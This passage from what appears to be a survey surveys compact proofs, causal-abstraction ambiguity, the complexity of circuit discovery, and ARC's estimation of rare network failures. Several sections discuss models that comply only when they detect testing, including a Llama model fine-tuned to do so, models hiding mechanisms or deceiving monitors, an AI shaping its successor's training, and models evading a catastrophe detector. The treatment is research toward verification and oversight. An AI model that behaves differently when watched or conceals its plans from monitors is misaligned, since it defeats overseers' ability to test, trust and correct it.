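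Changing the network in this way can make larger networks verifiable. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed normalisation from a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with very little loss in its ability to predict text. He also replaced the attention heads he needed with short programs, because ordinary attention multiplies varying quantities together, which is difficult for the solvers that check such claims. He then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts, and that small changes to its final activations never alter the choice.

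Somani says explicitly that he verified something he had built, not the original model. The verifier also checks the prompts one at a time, so the explanation does not shorten the proof as it does in the four-number task. On a very similar task with brackets, the circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads.

Compact proofs of a whole network's accuracy exist only for tiny networks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 20 million times as many as the four-number transformer, and 96 layers instead of one. Each small network also does only one task, with a known right answer for every input, whereas the features in a language model overlap and serve many purposes. Gross and his colleagues regard scaling as an open question that depends largely on whether interpretability itself will scale. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, considers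 provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" but values the project as a step towards alternatives.

### Accuracy and alignment

Even a perfect proof of this kind would not show that a model is aligned. The method can use any exactly defined score, but nobody has defined one for alignment.

The bounds are also averages, and proving that something never happens requires a bound of 100%. A guarantee of 95.3% on the four-number task leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, although it fails on only about 13,000. The shorter proofs leave more inputs uncertified.

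The method's defenders mostly make a more limited claim. In *40* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross presents proofs as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a model. An explanation that cannot support a proof of a property as simple as accuracy is unlikely to support a proof of a harder one. The slides for *Compact Proofs* (2024), an earlier Topos Institute talk, add that such a measure would be needed if AI systems took over the search for explanations. As with Claude's software proofs, a sound verifier could grade each explanation, so people would not have to trust the system that wrote it.

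This is a good reason to use compact proofs on small networks, where wrong explanations have passed other tests. They are currently less helpful for large networks, because every explanation scores zero, so the scores don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

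## Why a complete causal model may be neither unique nor findable

Compact proofs begin with an explanation that skilled people have already found for a small network. A proof for a large network would require finding an explanation that covers the whole network. Several incompatible explanations might fit equally well, or a good one might exist that no feasible search would find.

### Behaviour does not fix mechanism

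The two-unit network computes |x1 − x2| by adding ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). A network with a single hidden unit, plus a direct connection from the inputs to the output, can compute the same function:

y = x2 − x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2).

If x1 is larger, this is x2 − x1 + 2(x1 − x2) = x1 − x2. Otherwise the ReLU is zero and the result is x2 − x1. The two networks agree on every input, so they can't be told apart by their outputs.

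An intervention distinguishes the two networks. On the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, setting ReLU(x1 − x2) to zero changes the output from 0.7 to 0 in the two-unit network, but to −0.7 in the other. The two-unit network is also easier to verify. Interval bounds prove y ≤ 2 for the two-unit network but only y ≤ 3 for the other, because they add the maximum of x2 − x1, which is 1, to the maximum of the ReLU term, which is 2.

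Anyone who has the weights knows which of the two networks they have, but even a network with known weights can have several explanations.

### Several explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues investigated this in 2025 with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, then listed the candidate explanations and checked each against the usual criteria. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and one part could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms, more than one algorithm passed the interchange test, and a single algorithm could match several places in the same network equally well. Sun and Toneva describe the outcome as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

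The two-unit network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose its inputs can only be 0 or 1, and its output counts as "true" if y is above 0.25. The network then computes whether the inputs differ. The first hidden unit is on when only x1 is 1, and the second when only x2 is 1. The last step could be described as "true if at least one unit is on" or "true if exactly one unit is on". Both descriptions are correct for every input because the units are never on together.

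A slightly larger network has two circuits for the same job. For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) also equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the output is half of this expression plus half of h1 + h2, and the answer is still "true" above 0.25. If either half is deleted, the other still contributes 0.5 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the network makes no mistakes. Neither half is necessary, because each is sufficient on its own. A researcher who found only one would have a circuit that scores perfectly but leaves out half the network.

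Complete coverage would remove the ambiguity about circuits, because a model that accounts for every component must include both halves. It would also settle which interpretation of the last step is right if the claim to be proved involves forcing both units on. Doing so in the original network gives y = 2 and the answer "true", so "at least one" is right and "exactly one" is wrong. If the claim concerns only real inputs, there is no basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

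The lack of a unique explanation doesn't matter for a rule about outputs. If two explanations are both accurate on every input, either one leads to a valid proof of the same fact, and one proof is enough. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, that an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network. The ambiguity matters more for a rule about reasons, such as the rule that a model's answer must not depend on what a test is expected to reward. If one acceptable explanation contains a variable for the expected reward and another does not, the verdict depends on which explanation the verifier receives.

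### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

How many algorithms fit a network depends on how freely researchers may translate between the two. In most studies the translation is linear, which means that it rewrites a layer's activations along new axes and nothing more. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under interchange interventions, if five conditions hold:

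- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Roughly, the translation itself computes the algorithm, almost regardless of how the network works. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so a complicated enough function can identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the reverse function can return activations that make the network output whatever answer the algorithm would give.

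The two-unit network breaks the second condition, because the inputs 0.9 and 0.2 give the same hidden activations as 0.8 and 0.1. No translation can recover x1 from its hidden layer, so an algorithm that needs x1 there cannot match the network. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if it computes with exact numbers.

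They also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Ann and Tom met at the station. Tom gave the ticket to". The algorithm records in its one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task.

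The algorithm passed every interchange test on untrained models of all sizes, with random weights, when the translation was flexible enough. These models could not do the task, so the theorem's last condition did not hold. The translation itself had evidently learned the task from the examples used to fit it. In a separate experiment on a small network with random weights, the most flexible translation passed more than 80% of the tests.

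One algorithm, which copies its first input and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% with every translation the researchers tried, even the flexible ones. They attribute this to the translation still being too simple, since the information seemed to be present.

### What would justify a limit on the translation

An obvious response is to allow only linear translations. With that limit, the sentence-completion algorithm came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as one would expect if the test detects a real mechanism. But this limit relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found concepts that some networks store in other ways. A linear search could miss a deceptive plan stored in such a way. Sutter and colleagues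 favour linear translations intuitively but admit that they cannot give a formal argument for them. The linear translation also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

Another option is to require the translation to work on new kinds of cases. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data, which is a good reason to reject it as an explanation. But passing such a test would still only provide evidence from samples, which is not enough for a safety proof.

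Compact proofs limit the translation differently, because the verifier has to carry it out and bound its errors. If the translation effectively contains a table of every input and its answer, checking it takes about as long as checking the network on every input, so a short proof can't use such a translation. For rules about outputs, this seems to me a better justification than linearity for limiting the translation, because it doesn't depend on how networks store information.

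It helps less with rules about reasons, because a short proof about a variable does not show that people have named the variable correctly.

Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that have no effect on the task, then measure how well a linear translation can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models work the same way, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as closely as it resembles its own original. They tried this on 600 transformers built from six known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a duplicate-finding algorithm scored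 0.01.

If a small model worked like a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But the method's score is a statistical estimate and again relies on linear translation. The method also requires knowing beforehand which components don't matter.

### What behavioural tests cannot separate

People who have no access to a model's weights face a more basic ambiguity. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats alignment testing as a problem of inference from limited data. A test is a finite procedure that produces a record of the model's behaviour. Two hypotheses about the model, A and B, are indistinguishable under the test if

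P(record | A) = P(record | B) for every possible record.

Suppose model A always follows the rules, while model B follows them only when something suggests it is being tested. If B never breaks a rule during the test, both models produce the same records, and no analysis of those records can tell them apart. Passing the test therefore shows only that a model belongs to a group that includes both A and B. Santos-Grueiro proves this for models that can detect signs of evaluation, given assumptions about which models are possible and what the tester can observe.

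The result nearly restates its assumptions, but those assumptions are realistic. He fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that standard training methods can produce such models. It does not show that developers produce them by accident, although the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some reason for concern.

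Exact indistinguishability also requires B to recognise tests very reliably. If B mistakes one test in 100 for real use and misbehaves each time, 1,000 tests will almost certainly expose it, but if it makes that mistake only once in a million tests, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Realistic tests are therefore valuable, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim otherwise. He concludes that certifying alignment would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

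The weights supply that information. For someone who can read the code, as Pérez-Acle puts it, the remaining obstruction is "computational, not informational".

### How hard it is to find a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation finding circuits could take. It analyses multi-layer perceptrons, which also make up a large part of every transformer, and treats each unit as a separate component. A circuit is *local* if it has to match the network only on given inputs, and *global* if it has to match on all inputs.

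The two-unit network shows the difference. On the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the first hidden unit is enough by itself, because the second produces zero. A global circuit needs both units. In general, the two questions are:

*Local: is there a circuit C of at most u units with C(x) = M(x) for the given x?*

*Global: is there a circuit C of at most u units with C(x) = M(x) for every x?*

The local question is NP-complete, so a program can translate it into a logic puzzle that existing solvers often handle well in practice. The global question is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder. For this question, even confirming that a proposed circuit is right is a separate verification problem, because the circuit must be checked on every input.

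Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions, including these:

| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that suffices alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few units that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The number of small sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
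| A sufficient circuit with one unit known to be essential to it | fast | open |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs but not another | fast | open |

The "#P" problems require counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one. Many of the hard questions stay hard for networks with few layers, so using shallower models would not make them easier. Unless standard complexity assumptions are wrong, no fast method can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or as close to the smallest as one likes.

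For the fast case in the fifth row, suppose we remove the units one at a time, in any order, until none is left. If the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, it must become wrong at some step, and the unit removed at that step is essential to the circuit that remained just before. Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds such a step in about 20 runs for a million units. The resulting circuit works, but it may contain many units that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs.

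Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods solve roughly this easier problem. One such method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes a component whenever doing so barely changes the behaviour. It is fast, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in general. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and circuits that match a network on one dataset may fail elsewhere.

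Researchers can also get useful answers to narrower questions. If they suspect that the units in a particular group act as backups for one another, they can test whether removing any combination of them changes the output on a given input. A group of 20 units has about a million combinations, which is feasible to test however large the rest of the network is.

### What the hardness results say about trained networks

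Like the hardness results for verification, these theorems concern the worst case, so a trained network might still have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting results and often produce circuits that do not match the network.

 

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. The paper proposes a way to certify that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. It also notes that Hadad and colleagues have used network verification to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input.

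Failures of this kind are weak evidence that the problem is hard, because poor methods could equally explain them. Training can also make the search easier. OpenAI's weight-sparse models had much smaller circuits than ordinary models, though nobody proved that these circuits were the smallest possible. A proof needs only a circuit small enough to check, not the smallest one. To settle the question, researchers would need a measure of structure that predicts how hard a given network is to explain, and they do not have one.

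### Concealment and ordinary training

Some networks may be hard to explain because someone designed them to be. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some programs can be written so that no efficient method can uncover how they work, even with access to the complete code. ARC accepts that this would make analyzing finished weights hopeless in the worst case.

Ordinary training probably does not produce such networks. It changes weights in small steps that reduce the error on examples, and hiding a mechanism does not reduce that error. Elaborate concealment would also bring no benefit until most of it was in place, so small steps would be unlikely to build it. This argument is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

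It is weaker when training rewards concealment, which may happen if developers penalise a model whenever a monitoring tool detects a bad plan. A malicious developer, or an AI system that can influence the training of its successor, might also hide something on purpose. Even when nothing has been hidden, a network can be unreadable if its behaviour depends on thousands of small effects with no common pattern.

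### Building the explanation during training

To get around concealment, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That structure may be impossible to find in the finished weights, but the developer ran the process that produced them and could observe it. Such a record would also bring neural networks closer to Dijkstra's advice that a program and its proof should grow together. An ARC researcher writes that the organisation believes this monitoring is necessary for tools that a model cannot fool.

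His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle completely describe the finished network, because anyone could use them to rerun the training and get the same weights. This description is very short, but using it takes as long as the original training, and it explains nothing about how the network chooses a move. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

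The proposal is at an early stage. The researcher says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag". The proposal would also be hard to carry out. Saving a model with 100 billion weights at every one of 100,000 training steps would take about 20 petabytes at two bytes per weight, so a program would probably have to build the explanation during training. The developer would also have to observe every later round of training. A customer who receives only the finished weights would have to trust the developer's record or repeat the training.

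### How firmly each barrier stands

None of the theorems shows that a particular trained network lacks a short and accurate explanation. They differ in what they do establish:

| Barrier | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms | Proved | Nothing further; one example is enough |
| One network can have several explanations that pass the usual tests | Proved for small networks | Which interventions the tests include |
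| Unrestricted translation matches any algorithm to any network | Proved | The five conditions on the network and task |
| Tests cannot separate a model that always complies from one that complies only when tested | Proved | The second model never slipping during a test |
| Finding small circuits is intractable | Proved for the worst case only | Standard assumptions about complexity |
| Some programs can hide their workings from efficient examiners | Worst case only | Unproved cryptographic assumptions |
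| Large trained networks are among the hard cases | Conjectured | How much usable structure training creates |
| Ordinary training does not conceal mechanisms, or a record of training would reveal them | Conjectured hope, not a barrier | How structure forms during training |

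## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure instead of proving there are none

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cause a catastrophe, but good evidence that it does so less than once in a billion uses would still be valuable. Ordinary testing can hardly supply that evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to deduce such failure rates from a network's weights, and its clearest success so far is with untrained networks.

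### What a record without failures shows

If a model fails on each input with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n passes leave plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. A thousand tests without a failure therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, which would take a single machine 95 years at one test a second.

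When the true failure rate is far below 1/n, n tests will almost always show no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. That difference may matter a great deal after release, when a model answers far more questions than it did in testing.

The 3/n limit also holds only for inputs that resemble the tests. Users who search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) make rare inputs common. The three billion tests would have to come from the inputs the model will receive in deployment, which nobody knows in advance. A model that detects that it is being tested could still behave differently in use.

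Developers who cannot establish a failure rate in this way can offer a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may combine test results with evidence about monitoring, access restrictions and tasks the model cannot do. A safety case can be a sensible basis for a decision, but people have to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence. If the argument relies on tests that found no failures, the 3/n limit still applies.

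### Estimates by deduction

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, studied a kind of reasoning that lies between testing and proof. A *heuristic argument* deduces an estimate step by step, as a proof would, but fills any gap with a default guess. The default is to treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them. If E stands for the average, the default guess for a product is

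E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

The two-unit network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, needs only one such guess. Suppose each input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A short calculation shows that each hidden unit has an average of 1/6, so the average of y is 1/3. Averages add up whether or not the units are related, so this step involves no guessing. The average of y² is harder:

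E[y²] = E[h1²] + E[h2²] + 2E[h1·h2].

The first two terms are 1/12 each. If we know nothing about how the units are related, we estimate the average of their product as 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, which gives a total of 2/9. If we then learn that the units are never both positive, we know their product is always zero, and the estimate falls to 1/6, which is the exact value.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by two. This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. But the same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic argument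 can assign a probability of 1 to a conclusion and still be wrong, because the probability doesn't account for connections nobody has noticed.

A valid correction can make an estimate worse until further corrections are made. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate for the number of pairs of primes that differ by two. Further corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower it to about 1.32 times the original estimate, which appears to agree with actual counts. The original estimate was closer to that figure than the doubled one.

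Christiano and his co-authors wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Returning the midpoint of the bounds that people can prove would not work. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six.

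Estimates are attractive for neural networks because they can treat many small unexplained errors as independent, whereas a compact proof has to assume that they all add up in the same direction. But an estimate doesn't come with a guarantee, so a verifier that approved systems based on one would not be sound. An unnoticed connection between the errors could make the true failure rate much higher than estimated.

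### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that are good enough to use in training a model. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple scheme in which a second AI system, a catastrophe detector, inspects each of the model's answers and outputs 1 if the answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for kinds of input that raise the detector's average output, and adjust the model to lower it. A model more capable than the detector might learn to produce catastrophic answers that the detector misses, a problem ARC hopes to deal with separately. The other difficulty is that sampling takes far too long to measure the average when catastrophes are rare.

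Knowledge of the network's structure could make the probability of rare failures much faster to estimate. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10^18. The 10^−18 estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they shared a cause and always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

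In 2025 ARC adopted a standard for estimators of this kind, the *matching sampling principle*. It is a conjecture. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation, that together meet four conditions at any chosen tolerance ε:

- The explanation is no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights.
- The estimator takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
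- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error to expect from 1/ε² random samples.
- It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its answer from the weights and never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition, though the idea is fairly clear. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 cases it has checked, so if there are 2^n possible inputs, its estimate is 100/2^n. That estimate can move to 1 only when the explanation gives a reason for all those ones. The estimator may pick cases at random, as long as it infers nothing about the others. ARC is this strict because a deceptive model, or part of one, could behave well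 in every case that anyone happened to check.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole: the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could meet every condition by copying it without analyzing the network. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, a context c, and asking for the average output in a context chosen at random. A context of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible values, so an explanation about as long as the weights cannot list all the answers. The error condition then applies to the average over contexts.

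Matching the accuracy of sampling would not by itself help with rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance of a detector's output is about p, so the principle allows an error of ε√p. For a probability of one in a billion and a budget of a million runs, that error is about 30 times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, including those with no useful structure, would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

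The explanation is meant for the estimator, so no person has to understand it. ARC expects it to be in some formal language, and it could be as large and unreadable as the network. Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can follow, whereas ARC wants a full one that an algorithm can use.

The estimate may depend on the explanation being true, unlike the bound from a compact proof. ARC does not require its estimator to check the explanation, because checking could take far too long. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, an explaining program runs alongside training and takes no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. The guarantee would then come from a theorem about the explaining program, and it would hold on average over the random choices made in training. Even if explaining a model took as much computation as training it,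 ARC would consider that well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### Whether everything surprising has an explanation

ARC is confident that deduction can keep up with sampling because it believes that when a circuit's behavior differs from a simple estimate by too much to be chance, something in the circuit's structure must be responsible. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs a single bit. A simple argument gives an estimate that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 random samples would reveal. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, which would make their outputs match more often than those of independent parts. Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation would then identify those ten bits, and the estimator would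 try all 1,024 settings. If it had time for only 512, it would treat the rest as evenly split and do only slightly better than sampling.

The general belief is called the *no-coincidence principle*, a name that Christiano attributes to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) formulates it as the belief that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. The first plausible argument may still be wrong, but when an argument fails, as it did for neighbouring primes, there should be a better one that accounts for the failure.

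Mathematics offers some support. Christiano and his co-authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. Mathematicians may also prefer problems with tidy explanations, so the result may not carry over to language models, whose weights aren't chosen for tidiness.

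ARC has proposed a formal conjecture to test the idea on reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. A circuit that works on 3n bits has 2^(2n) possible inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its bits thoroughly, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2^n of them should do so, or about a million when n = 20. It would be an extremely unlikely coincidence if none did.

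The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that accepts at least one short explanation for each circuit with this strange property, and accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the verifier may wrongly accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture could therefore be true even if some circuits with the property have no short proof of it. It concerns only whether explanations exist, so proving it would not give anyone a way to find them.

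### Rare outputs of small language models

The first experiments on language models, in 2024, gave results unfavorable to the methods that ARC most wanted to develop. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top-ranked output when the input was random text of a certain kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

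Two of their methods used *importance sampling*, which looks for inputs that produce the token and draws them more often. If a method makes such an input 1,000 times more likely, it counts each one drawn as a thousandth of a success, which keeps the estimate correct on average. But it has to find these inputs first, which may be impossible. For example, a model could compute a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the hash's output as random would still let someone estimate the probability of that output without finding such an input.

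Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need to find an input that produces the token. The main one collects the activations at the end of the network from 65,536 runs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations would produce the token.

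Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. A simpler method, which assumed that the gap between the token's score and the top score followed a bell curve, hardly improved on always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the independence-based approach because it could lead to new ways of training, whereas training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

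Treating uncorrelated parts as independent can cause serious errors. In the two-unit network with random inputs, the difference x1 − x2 and its absolute value |x1 − x2| are uncorrelated, yet the difference completely determines the absolute value. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that assuming independence mostly leads to overestimates for rare outputs. They also criticise the earlier scoring because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

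Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For instance, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, copies them, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them plausible. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the independence-based method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit, the independence-based method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

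The new method relies on a fitted description of typical activations, so its estimates can still be wrong if that description is poor. Neither this method nor the older independence-based one is mechanistic by ARC's current definition, because both use samples to learn about the activations. The experiments also cover only single tokens and artificial text, which is far from the case of a model carrying out a harmful plan over many steps.

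### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's approach had a better result in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Their networks consist only of MLP layers with n units each, and the weights and inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate that network's average output, so a general fact about random networks is not enough.

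The method describes the activations in each layer by their *cumulants*, a family of summary statistics. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each unit varies and how far pairs of units vary together. Higher ones measure how the activations depart from a bell curve. The estimator works forward from the inputs:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
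2. At each set of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials and uses them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the last layer, it reports the estimated averages.

In the two-unit network, a short list of cumulants gives a good estimate of the average output but a poor estimate of rare events. With uniform inputs, the difference x1 − x2 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/6. Using only these two numbers and assuming a bell curve gives an estimate of 0.326 for the average of y, close to the true value of 0.333. But it also gives y a 1.4% chance of exceeding 1, although y can never exceed 1. Rare events depend on the far ends of a distribution, where small errors in its shape matter most. Tracking higher cumulants can correct the shape but takes more computation.

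Wide random networks suit this method because each unit adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, once the network is wide enough and the target error small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but they believe it can be extended.

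Experiments with ReLU networks of up to 256 units per layer compared the estimates with averages from about 17 billion samples. At 256 units, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers expect greater width to restore the advantage, but do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become very deep. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, and their current programs compare less well in running time.

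In a test on rare events, the algorithm estimated how often the final value would exceed a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Sampling with that many samples does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695, but the algorithm remained better than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than that.

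Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to lower it. Ordinary training may never include an example of a rare disaster, in which case the network wouldn't learn to avoid it, but training on the estimate could make the disaster less likely without any examples. Wu and his colleagues tried this on a harmless task, training a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

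These networks were all untrained, with random weights, so they contained no learned algorithm to explain and no mechanism that training might have made hard to detect. The guarantees assume random weights and weaken as soon as training begins. Wu and his colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the method to future work. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, though not a full solution, on the narrow problem of networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

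### Obstacles to explaining trained models

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that its methods will extend to real models. His main concern is facts that a network learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the weights can explain those events. Researchers have to take some such facts as given. But if they also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, their explanation provides no protection against a model that behaves well only to pass its tests. He knew of no good way to decide which facts to take as given.

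The search for explanations could also waste effort. A model may represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity accounts for both. A program rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception. Explanations also have to cover things outside the network, because a model's weights cannot fully explain its success if it gets the right answers by using a calculator or asking people for help.

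ARC's answers have since become more definite. It no longer plans to accept any fact about a pure computation as given. For instance, losing its queen makes a chess-playing network less likely to win, and ARC now thinks an estimator should be able to deduce the size of this effect from the rules and the players' weights. An explanation would take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also sees less danger in learning about the data from samples, because training may have shaped a model to fool people but has not shaped the world to do so.

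To avoid wasted effort, ARC now wants a single explanation, about as long as the weights, of the structure that training put into the model, instead of a separate one for each behaviour. The estimator would handle details without structure and could use more computing time on them when a question requires it. The explanation would also include learned facts about how tools and other outside influences respond.

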